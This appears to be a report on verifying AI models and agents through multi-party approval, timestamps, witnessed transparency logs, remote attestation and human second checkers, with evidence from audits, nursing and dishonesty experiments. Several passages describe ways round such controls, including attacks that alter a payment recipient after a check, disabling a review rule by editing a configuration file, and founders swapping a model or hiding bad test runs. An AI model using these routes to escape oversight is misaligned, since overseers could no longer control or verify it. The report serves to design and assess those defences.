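Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 36 simulated attacks, nine in each of four areas of finance. When the agent could make payments directly, all 36 succeeded. A second version checked each request first, in the same software layer that ran the agent. It stopped payments that were too large, involved the wrong asset, relied on an expired mandate or lacked approval. But it let through 20 attacks, including those that changed the recipient after the check or reused an old approval. The full system stopped all 36, and every version accepted the eight legitimate payments. The test used fixed scenarios and no live language model, and the researchers point out that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is mandatory. The results show which condition blocks which attack, but not how often the system would fail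 in a real bank.

An approver also has to be someone other than the author. ContextNest makes this a formal rule, but applying it requires deciding who the author is. If a founder asks an AI agent to write a change and then approves it, the record shows two different names even though the founder was behind both steps. It would be safer to count whoever gave the instruction as an author. Whether a separate AI agent could serve as the second approver depends largely on which faults it would catch.

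Approvers need to see what they are approving, and they cannot tell from a 64-character hash alone whether a file is the right one. If one founder's script displays the hash and a second founder signs it, the second founder is trusting the script. The second founder should instead obtain the file independently and compute its hash on a separate device.

### Who can remove the rule

By default, ContextNest doesn't enforce its rule against approving one's own work, and new documents become available to AI agents as soon as someone creates them. Sulpovar and colleagues consider this default suitable for prototypes and for people who work alone. Switching to governed mode takes a one-line change to a configuration file, and a separate file lists who may review what. Anyone who can edit these files without a second approval could presumably turn the rule off, publish a document and turn the rule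 back on. The hash-chained history might reveal this later, but it wouldn't stop the agents from using the document before then.

An administrator who can change the rules is in effect a sole key holder, whatever the policy requires. Gong and colleagues therefore treat control over the rules as a separate layer of their design, which covers who holds the signing keys, who can upgrade the software and who can revoke permissions. They suggest that important rule changes could require a waiting period and more approvals than an ordinary payment. Even then, they note, the approvals prove only that a change was signed with the configured keys, not that it was wise.

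The two founders' account with their hosting company may matter more than their rule about signatures. If one founder's email address can reset the account's password, that founder can probably replace the whole server, including the program that checks the signatures. Wu and colleagues' method is meant to find routes like this. The founders could require both signatures for any change to the list of approvers, and have the hosting company notify the clinic of every password reset. A more direct test would be for one founder to try to replace the model without the other's help while the clinic watches.

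Gong and colleagues want the approval system to block actions by default if it breaks down. They also want the organisation to decide in advance who may use a manual procedure in an emergency and what records they must keep. Without such a plan, people are likely to improvise a bypass during the first serious outage and may forget to close it.

### Multi-party approval at AI companies

The leading AI companies describe divided approval mainly as a way to protect model weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without the company's safeguards.

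In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. No employee would have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought even new AI labs without large resources could do this, and said it was putting such controls in place itself. In October 2024 it followed up with a plan, which it described as non-binding, to end permanent access to model weights through multi-party authorisation and compulsory code review. The plan is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

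Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes a working system for controlling access to model weights. Employees who need access must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the access expires automatically. This meets several of the conditions for a valid approval, although the description doesn't make clear how narrowly the permission is tied to a particular action. The controls on code were less uniform. Anthropic required additional reviews for "some changes" to repositories that contained weights or security infrastructure, and it used Claude to help review routine changes.

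The report also put "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope, defining them as people who have permanent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These include the employees who use the two-party system. A second approval should still make theft harder for them, but the standard did not guarantee that it would stop them. Before a revision that month, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

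The current commitment is less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, commits the company to "maintain or improve" the 2025 protections. Its summary names several safeguards against misuse but refers to the rest as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It links to an announcement that lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 controls. The policy also allows the details to change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Two-party control or something comparable is therefore probably still in place, but Anthropic could replace it.

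Anthropic puts more weight on detection in its newer public goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Such records could reveal that someone had bypassed an approval, probably after the event. Anthropic left some details out of the public version of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

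OpenAI gives less detail about its approvals. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "multi-party approval" among its access controls for unreleased model weights. It does not specify how many people must approve, how long an approval lasts or who can waive the requirement.

All of this is the companies' own account, and outsiders have publicly confirmed much less. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements, but the design may differ from what the software enforces. Both companies also cite ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. But neither company reports in its document whether an auditor tried to reach the weights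 with only one approval, or how often employees had used an exception. Anthropic did have exceptions, since in May 2025 it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps.

Neither company explains in its public description of its approval system whether its most senior people could switch the system off. Anthropic does argue, in its recommendations for the industry as a whole, that once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, developers will probably need controls or monitoring that stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use of the models. The company adds that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

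## How outside timestamps, challenges and checkpoints work

Dividing a key limits who can change the founders' model, but it doesn't show the clinic when the founders ran their test or whether they have rewritten the results since. To show that, the founders need items they cannot make themselves.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, state the principle behind outside timestamps, challenges and checkpoints. To show that a document is newer than a given moment, its author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then, as when a hostage is photographed holding today's newspaper. To show that it is older, the author must use it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the post office postmarking it.

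### Challenges

The digital counterpart of the newspaper is a challenge, a long random number that engineers also call a nonce. The clinic picks one and sends it to the founders, who include it in their answer and sign the whole thing. They can't have signed before the clinic sent the number unless they guessed it. The chance of guessing a 64-bit number is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

But the signature may be new while the contents are old. A founder could take last year's results, add today's number and sign both. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out this gap in *RFC 9334*, a guide to checking computers remotely, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

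The clinic's number can show when the test was run only if the test's content depends on it. Suppose the founders' test program writes invented patient letters and uses the number to fill in the names, dates and doses. Nobody could have run the model on those exact letters before the clinic issued the number. If the number only chose 200 letters from a fixed set of 5,000, the founders could run all 5,000 in advance and look up the answers.

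The clinic can run the same program to confirm that the letters match its number. Confirming that the answers came from the founders' model is harder and requires either a copy of the model or evidence from the machine that ran it.

### Timestamps

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, set out the IETF's procedure for getting a timestamp from an outside authority:

1. The founders hash their report and send the authority the hash, usually with a random number of their own.
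2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for its type. It must not examine the hash any further.
3. The authority signs a statement containing the hash, the time, a unique serial number and the founders' random number.
4. The founders check that the statement matches their request. Their random number protects them from accepting an old reply.

The statement doesn't name the founders, so it shows that the report existed but not who wrote it. They should sign the report and then get a timestamp for the signature. This also helps if someone later steals their signing key, because the timestamp shows that the signature is older than the theft.

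*RFC 3161* allows an organisation to run its own timestamping authority for internal use, but a timestamp the founders issued to themselves would be worthless to the clinic.

A timestamp from an outside authority still depends on that single authority. Anyone who steals its key can backdate documents, and Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any statement signed with that key, including the genuine ones. As remedies, they suggest an audit trail of everything the authority has issued and a second timestamp from a different authority.

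Ten years earlier, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta had aimed for schemes in which users couldn't backdate a document even with the service's help. In one of their designs, the service links the hashes of all the documents it receives into a chain. To backdate a document, someone would have to change every later value in the chain, including any that the service had already published. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and was still printing its latest hash in the *New York Times* in 2018. A forger would therefore have to alter old copies of the newspaper, including those in libraries. In the other design, the document's own hash determines which other users must date and sign it, so the author can't choose people who would help with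 a false date.

Faster computers or better attacks may also eventually break a timestamp's cryptography. Before that happens, the holder can renew the timestamp by getting a new one from a stronger system. Bayer and colleagues correct a mistake in the 1991 paper by requiring the new timestamp to cover both the document and the old certificate. If it covered only the certificate, someone who later learned to construct two documents with the same hash could attach the certificate to the wrong one.

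### Bracketing a test between two moments

Suppose the clinic sends its number at 10:00 on Tuesday and an outside authority timestamps the founders' results at 16:00. If the results depend on the number, the founders produced them within those six hours.

They may still have picked the best of several attempts, since language models usually generate text partly at random. They can leave less room for this by promising in advance to derive the model's random choices from the clinic's number too. A rerun using those choices should then give nearly the same answers, although small differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic can still change the occasional word.

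### A transparency log with four entries

If the founders timestamp each document separately, they could later drop any of them without anyone noticing. A transparency log links the documents in a list that its keeper can only add to, built so that outsiders can check that nothing earlier has changed.

Imagine a log with four entries. Real hashes have 64 characters, but two digits are enough here:

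- the test plan, with hash 12;
- the model file, with hash 45;
- the test results, with hash 7;
- the approval to release, with hash 30.

The log combines the hashes in pairs. Under the toy rule, it multiplies the left hash by 3 and the right hash by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits.

- **Plan and model:** 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which becomes 51.
- **Results and approval:** 3 × 7 + 7 × 30 = 231, which becomes 31.
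- **The two pairs:** 3 × 51 + 7 × 31 = 370, which becomes 70.

This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final number, 70, is its root. The founders sign a checkpoint that contains the log's name, its size (four entries) and its root, and the clinic keeps a copy.

Suppose the founders secretly replace the model file with one whose hash is 46. The first pair becomes 3 × 12 + 7 × 46 = 358, or 58. The root becomes 3 × 58 + 7 × 31 = 391, or 91, which doesn't match the clinic's checkpoint.

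The clinic can also confirm that a particular entry is in the log without seeing the others. To prove that the test results are in it, the founders send the results and two numbers, 30 and 51. The clinic hashes the results itself and gets 7. It combines 7 with 30 to get 31, then combines 51 with 31 to get 70, which matches the checkpoint. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for countersigning checkpoints, includes a sample checkpoint for a log of 20,852,163 entries. Proving that any one entry is in that log would take at most 25 hashes.

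A third check shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one. Next month the founders add two entries with hashes 22 and 9, which combine to 3 × 22 + 7 × 9 = 129, or 29. The new root is 3 × 70 + 7 × 29 = 413, or 13. The founders sign a checkpoint with six entries and root 13, and send the clinic the number 29. The clinic combines its old root, 70, with 29 and also gets 13, so the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the founders had swapped the model file in the meantime, the new root would have been 3 × 91 + 7 × 29 = 476, or 76. (Other log sizes may need a few more numbers, but the method is the same.)

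The toy rule is easy to cheat. Raising the plan's hash by 7 and lowering the model's by 3 leaves the root at 70, and the founders could work backwards to find a false number that completes a proof. Nobody knows how to do either with a hash function like SHA-256.

The best-known logs of this kind list the certificates that identify websites. According to the IETF's *RFC 9162*, the logs are meant to let anyone look for suspect certificates, and software should eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log.

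### Why a log needs witnesses

All these checks start from the checkpoint each reader holds, so they can't expose a fork, which log engineers call a split view. The founders could sign root 70 for the clinic and root 91 for the insurer, then extend each version separately, and both readers would keep receiving valid proofs.

A witness is an independent party that countersigns checkpoints. Before signing, it checks that the new checkpoint extends the last one it signed for that log. A witness that had signed root 70 would therefore refuse to sign root 91, and an insurer that required the witness's signature would reject the second version.

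According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one trusted witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Showing that all readers see the same log requires several witnesses and a rule about how many must sign. If readers require signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses must have signed both. In general, a fork can succeed under a *k*-of-*n* rule only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses break their promise by signing both checkpoints.

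The rule works only if readers rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a transparency log, pointed out that if two readers trust entirely different sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. The clinic and the insurer would need to agree on their witnesses beforehand.

Witnessing is in use but still new. Volunteers in different places run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small machines with open-source hardware and software. A single team is responsible for all of them, and transparency.dev wants more independent groups to take part. In 2026, transparency.dev was running witnesses for staging, the trial stage before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. IPng, another operator, had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs but was also still building its production witness.

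The founders may not want to publish entries about patient records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes keeping the log private and sending witnesses only the checkpoints, which reveal how many entries the log has and how often it grows. The company must declare the maximum time between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. That interval also limits backdating. With hourly checkpoints and a witness that takes five minutes to respond, the founders could misdate an entry by up to 65 minutes.

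Mih distinguishes real witnesses from two weaker arrangements. A service that dates each checkpoint without comparing it to the previous one would sign both root 70 and root 91. A witness that the founders run themselves is only another copy of their log. Even a real witness can't detect a second log that the founders keep secret, so Mih's claim that a witnessed log is "complete" covers only what the founders chose to enter.

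### Remote attestation

A witnessed log still can't show the clinic which file the founders' server is running. Remote attestation uses a processor that signs a description of the software it has loaded, with a key that its owner can't extract. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into roles, which would apply to the founders as follows:

- The **attester** is the founders' server, which produces the signed description.
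- The **endorser**, usually the manufacturer of the hardware, vouches that the processor protects its key and measures software correctly.
- The **reference value provider** supplies the hashes that approved software should have.
- The **verifier** compares the description with those hashes and applies a policy.
- The **relying party** is the clinic, which decides whether to send its patients' records.

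At the factory, the manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that loads the model. The verifier sends a challenge, which the processor signs together with the hashes. The verifier then checks the certificate, the challenge and each hash.

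This is an exception to the argument that dishonest founders could send the same files as honest ones. The founders control the server but don't have its processor's key, so they can't produce a valid signature for software that the server isn't running. The clinic has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead. If someone extracts a key from a processor, or one leaks from the factory, whoever has it can forge descriptions of the software a server is running. Researchers have found several attacks on this kind of hardware.

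The roles can also be separate in name only. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, and if the founders both supply the approved hashes and run the verifier, the clinic will get a favourable result for any software the founders have approved. The clinic should choose the verifier, and someone outside the company should inspect the software behind the hashes, because an approved program might include a remote login that an administrator could use to change the code after the processor has signed. Inspection works best with a "reproducible build", meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash.

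### In use: signed model files

Signing is the most established of these tools for AI models. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reports that NVIDIA adopted model signing in July 2025 for NGC, its catalogue of AI software. Users can check that they have the publisher's file, but the signature doesn't show whether a company that downloaded the model is using it.

Sigstore also runs a public transparency log called Rekor, and its *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper version for general use. The project plans to retire each instance of the new log after a while and replace it with another, so the founders should store the proofs alongside their files so that the clinic could still check an old signature offline.

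### In a live pilot: attested evaluations

If an evaluator sends private test questions to an AI company, the questions may leak into the training of later models. If the company sends its model to the evaluator instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of a way to avoid both risks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The researchers ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

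Both sides checked a signed hash of the software in a sealed environment on an NVIDIA H100 chip, then sent in their encrypted material. The environment was designed to run code only if both sides had approved it. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged the results.

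Trask and colleagues, half of whom are affiliated with Google, disclose three gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it but agreed to go ahead. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system because each build needs a private signing key. Google, which owned the model and hosted the machine, also used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report. The pilot protects well against an accidental leak of the questions, but much less against deliberate cheating by Google.

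An earlier prototype went further in one respect, by connecting the test to later use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three benchmarks on a small Llama model in a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud. The hardware signed a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the result. In their design, that statement goes into a transparency log, and each customer's answer later arrives with proof that it came from the model with that result, which is almost exactly what the clinic wants.

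The prototype was slow and expensive because it used ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the seal and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold. The pilot with Google used such a chip. Trask and colleagues, citing earlier work by NVIDIA, put its computing overhead below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

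Customers of the largest AI companies mostly can't get attested answers yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found that Google's service for Gemini didn't offer them and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a feature. The founders may find it easier to get them, since they run their own model and could rent suitable hardware.

### Prototypes and designs for AI agents and public decisions

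*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. The chip signed the hash of an agent's recorded outcome together with a fresh challenge and a description of the machine's state, so an attacker couldn't change the outcome without invalidating the signature. The experiment identified the model by a label instead of a hash of its file. It also left out the endorser, so it didn't test how a stranger would come to trust the machine.

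Another design does not rely on the agent's machine. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service an agent calls, such as a payment system, signs a receipt with its own key, and the receipts go into public logs with independent witnesses. The design allows for an attacker who could control the agent, its records and the whole infrastructure of the company running it. The receipts would supply the independent record needed to prove completeness, but only for services that take part. Zhao suggests that standards call for companies to have such a second record for every class of important action.

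A third proposal, in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency would put the hashes of its approved model, scoring rules and instructions into a transparency log when it adopts the policy. An independent verifier would later check that the machine had used exactly those. Applicants could then be confident that the agency hadn't changed the rules after reading their applications, though the rules might still be unfair.

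### Only proposed: training claims and licensed chips

A developer could commit to each version of a model during training by hashing the weights at regular intervals and timestamping each hash. An inspector could later pick two neighbouring versions, rerun the training between them and check whether the result matches the second. The timestamped hashes alone would show when each version existed, but not what data went into it.

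Attestation might eventually cover more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims that chips could help verify, including that a developer didn't use a prohibited dataset and that total computing stayed below a limit. The main obstacle is scale, because training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and the survey found that sealed environments on graphics chips didn't yet support several chips working together. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues still described clusters of sealed chips as a next step.

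Proposals for licensed chips would give the outside issuer a veto. Each chip would hold the issuer's public key and run at full speed only with a signed licence for that chip, valid until a certain date or for a certain amount of computing. The issuer could demand an inspection before renewing the licence. To prevent the owner from reusing an old licence, the chip could generate a challenge that the next licence must contain. A licence would show that the issuer had allowed the chip to run, but not what the chip computed. The issuer could also shut down every business that relied on these chips by refusing renewals, and anyone who stole the issuer's key could license any of the chips.

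### One test at the two-person company

The founders could combine the established tools in a test that takes three days.

1. On Monday they write a test plan, which covers the program that invents the letters, the scoring method, the pass mark and what happens if the test crashes. They hash the plan, the model file and its settings, and both sign the hashes. They get a timestamp, add the hashes to their log and have a witness countersign the checkpoint.
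2. At 10:00 on Tuesday they ask the clinic for a challenge. The clinic sends a random number and notes that it has done so.
3. They run the test once, using the number to fill in the letters and to set the model's random choices.
4. By 16:00 they have hashed and timestamped the complete results, good and bad, and added the hash to the log. They send the clinic the results, the witnessed checkpoint and proof that the results are included.
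5. On Wednesday they both sign an approval for the model hash they recorded on Monday, and the server loads that file.

The clinic can now check that the plan was written before the challenge, that the results were produced after the challenge and before the second timestamp, and that all the records refer to the same model. If the founders dislike their score and don't report it, the clinic will still have a record of the unanswered challenge and can ask why.

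The clinic still can't see which file the server loaded, so without attestation it has only the founders' word for it. Attestation could show which file was loaded, and the limit on using several chips probably wouldn't matter to the founders, because many open-weight models fit on one.

The clinic also cannot see any practice tests the founders ran before Monday. They may have tried twenty versions of the model and kept only the best. The fresh letters on Tuesday limit how much they gain from this, since a version that was merely lucky in practice has to do well again on letters that nobody has seen. But if the founders discovered in practice that the model sometimes invents allergies, the procedure would not require them to mention it.

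The test may also be poor. Invented letters will probably be tidier than real ones, with no smudged scans or contradictory drug lists. The founders also chose the pass mark. The clinic could read the plan on Monday and object before sending its number, but only if someone there knows enough about both patient records and language models to see what is missing.

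## Experiments and field studies of human second checkers

The clinic could hire an expert to read the founders' test plan and repeat part of the test. How much that would help depends on how people behave when they check someone else's work. Most of the useful evidence comes from studies outside AI, in factories, hospital wards and laboratory games.

### Auditors chosen by the polluter

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the regulator can strike off an auditor for a false report and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running. Plants paid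 about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four parts:

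1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' earned more. The average fee stayed the same, but the least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

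Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

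The new system cut that gap by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths. Some false reporting continued, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme. A stricter comparison within the same firms, which subtracts the colleges' readings from the auditors', also shows an improvement, but the result is less certain (*p* = 0.12).

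Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall reduction also depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, though they give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

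The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and often stayed over the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator's penalties rose with the level of pollution. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its responses when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. More honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

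### Why no single reform gets the credit

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would do little alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money or return it to the plant if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would deter auditors only weakly if plants still chose them, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

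There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after the colleges checked one of their clients in that group.

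Credit ratings also provide evidence on the effects of payment, and a rating is closer to an AI audit in that it's a judgement about risk. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams inside one rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business side, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Neither comparison was a randomised experiment, but both fit the pattern in Gujarat.

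### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. Neither nurse earns more if the dose is wrong, so hospitals are a good place to study how second checks perform without the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. A check is "primed" if the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for instance by asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?".

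In 2016, observers at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of these doses and included a flow chart explaining how to keep the check independent. Nurses carried out a second check on more than 93% of the doses that needed one, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors, defined broadly as any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Where policy required a second check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with it and 71 without it. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with the check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The estimate is very uncertain because only 231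 doses in this group had no check or an incomplete one.

The second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. Nurses may be good at judging when they need help, but nobody assigned the checks at random, and a nurse who asks for one may also be taking more care in other ways. Almost none of these checks were independent, so the Sydney data can't show whether independent checks work.

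They do show how much time the checks take. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, cite the hospital's average of 6.4 minutes per check, or an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day in total.

### What the other hospital studies add

A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking on hospital wards or in simulations. They rated three as good quality, and one of those measured only whether nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

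Three of the studies were randomised trials, each with a serious limitation:

- Kruse's 1992 trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. Two of them switched between single and double checks, and the third used double checks throughout. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. But the count relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all the wards as the trial went on.
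- Modic's 2016 trial covered 5,238 insulin injections in an American hospital. Double-checking appeared to cut the odds of an error by 28%, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. Nurses in the double-check group also reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group.
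- Douglass's 2018 simulation planted two errors in front of 43 pairs of nurses. The wrong dose got past 91% of the single-check group and 67% of the double-check group. All of the double-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The two groups handled different drugs, however, and nurses may be warier of insulin than of a sedative.

The other good-quality study that measured errors was an observational study in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error were 56% lower when a second nurse had checked the dose. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. They also noted that it might prevent rare but catastrophic errors, for which evidence is hard to find.

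The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended selective use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible because the evidence mostly concerns routine checks that were not independent or whose independence nobody recorded.

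Weak evidence can also make second checks look more effective than they are. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units which double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no second check had only 1.65 times the odds of the units that double-checked everything, a difference that could easily be chance. If second checks explained these results, the units without any should have had the highest odds. Perhaps some units are better at noticing and reporting their errors.

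### Why the second check becomes a formality

Hospitals rarely explain what an independent check is, which is part of the problem. Halligan and colleagues examined policies from 82 English hospital organisations. All required double-checking for at least some drugs and 63% mentioned that the check should be independent, but only 26% gave any detail on how to do this or why it mattered. Of the 48 medication safety officers they also surveyed, 4% thought that practice always matched the policy. Better instructions may not be enough, since the detailed ones in Sydney achieved little.

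*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks and four of ways to improve compliance. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a belief that the risk was low, and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders, training and barcode systems improved compliance in some studies, but few researchers had evaluated them well. Higher compliance might also mean only that nurses signed for more checks, since many studies counted a recorded check without establishing whether it was independent.

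A second person can make the first one less careful. Koyama and colleagues write that each nurse may rely on the other to catch mistakes, and that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, as observers saw in the simulation. These habits may not be limited to medicine. Halligan and colleagues cite a review of the chemical and aviation industries that found no improvement in error detection when two people did the checking.

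### When both people profit from the same lie

The nurses had nothing to gain from a mistake. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) examines the opposite case, in which a second person's report completes a profitable lie.

In one experiment, volunteers in Germany played a die-rolling game in pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw that report, then also rolled in private and reported a number. In the main version of the game, both players earned that number in euros if their reports matched, and nothing if they didn't. Two honest players should match on average once in six rounds, or about 3.3 times in 20.

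Other versions changed what B earned, and in one version a single person played both roles. Each two-person version had 20 pairs, and 36 people played alone.

| Version | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Honest play (expected) | 3.3 |
| B earns €1 whether or not the reports match | 8.3 |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 |
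| A and B each earn the matching number | 16.3 |

People paired with a partner who had the same stake in lying reported less honestly than people playing alone. In the main version, half of the B players claimed a match in all 20 rounds, which honest players would almost never get. Five A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five B players claimed a match every time.

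Giving B a flat fee halved the number of matches, but that was still more than twice the number expected from honest play. Some people evidently lie to help a partner even when they gain nothing themselves. Giving A the flat fee instead had a similar effect, even though B had the final say on whether the numbers matched.

Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main version and the flat-fee version in the UK and got similar results, and doubling the stakes made no clear difference. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) independently replicated the main version in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* and found the same pattern but a smaller effect. Loyalty to a partner may not fully explain this pattern. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an oath made people more honest, while commitment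 to another individual had no effect.

*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the wider set of experiments on groups. Leib has since written that dishonesty in groups is contagious, and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies hurt somebody. The die game had no obvious victim, because the money came from the researchers' budget.

The length of the relationship may also matter. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes a bribery game by Abbink in which some players kept the same partner and others got a new one each round. Bribery was less common among those who changed partners, arguably because they had less chance to build the trust that a corrupt deal needs. This gives some support to NIST's advice to rotate the people who approve sensitive actions.

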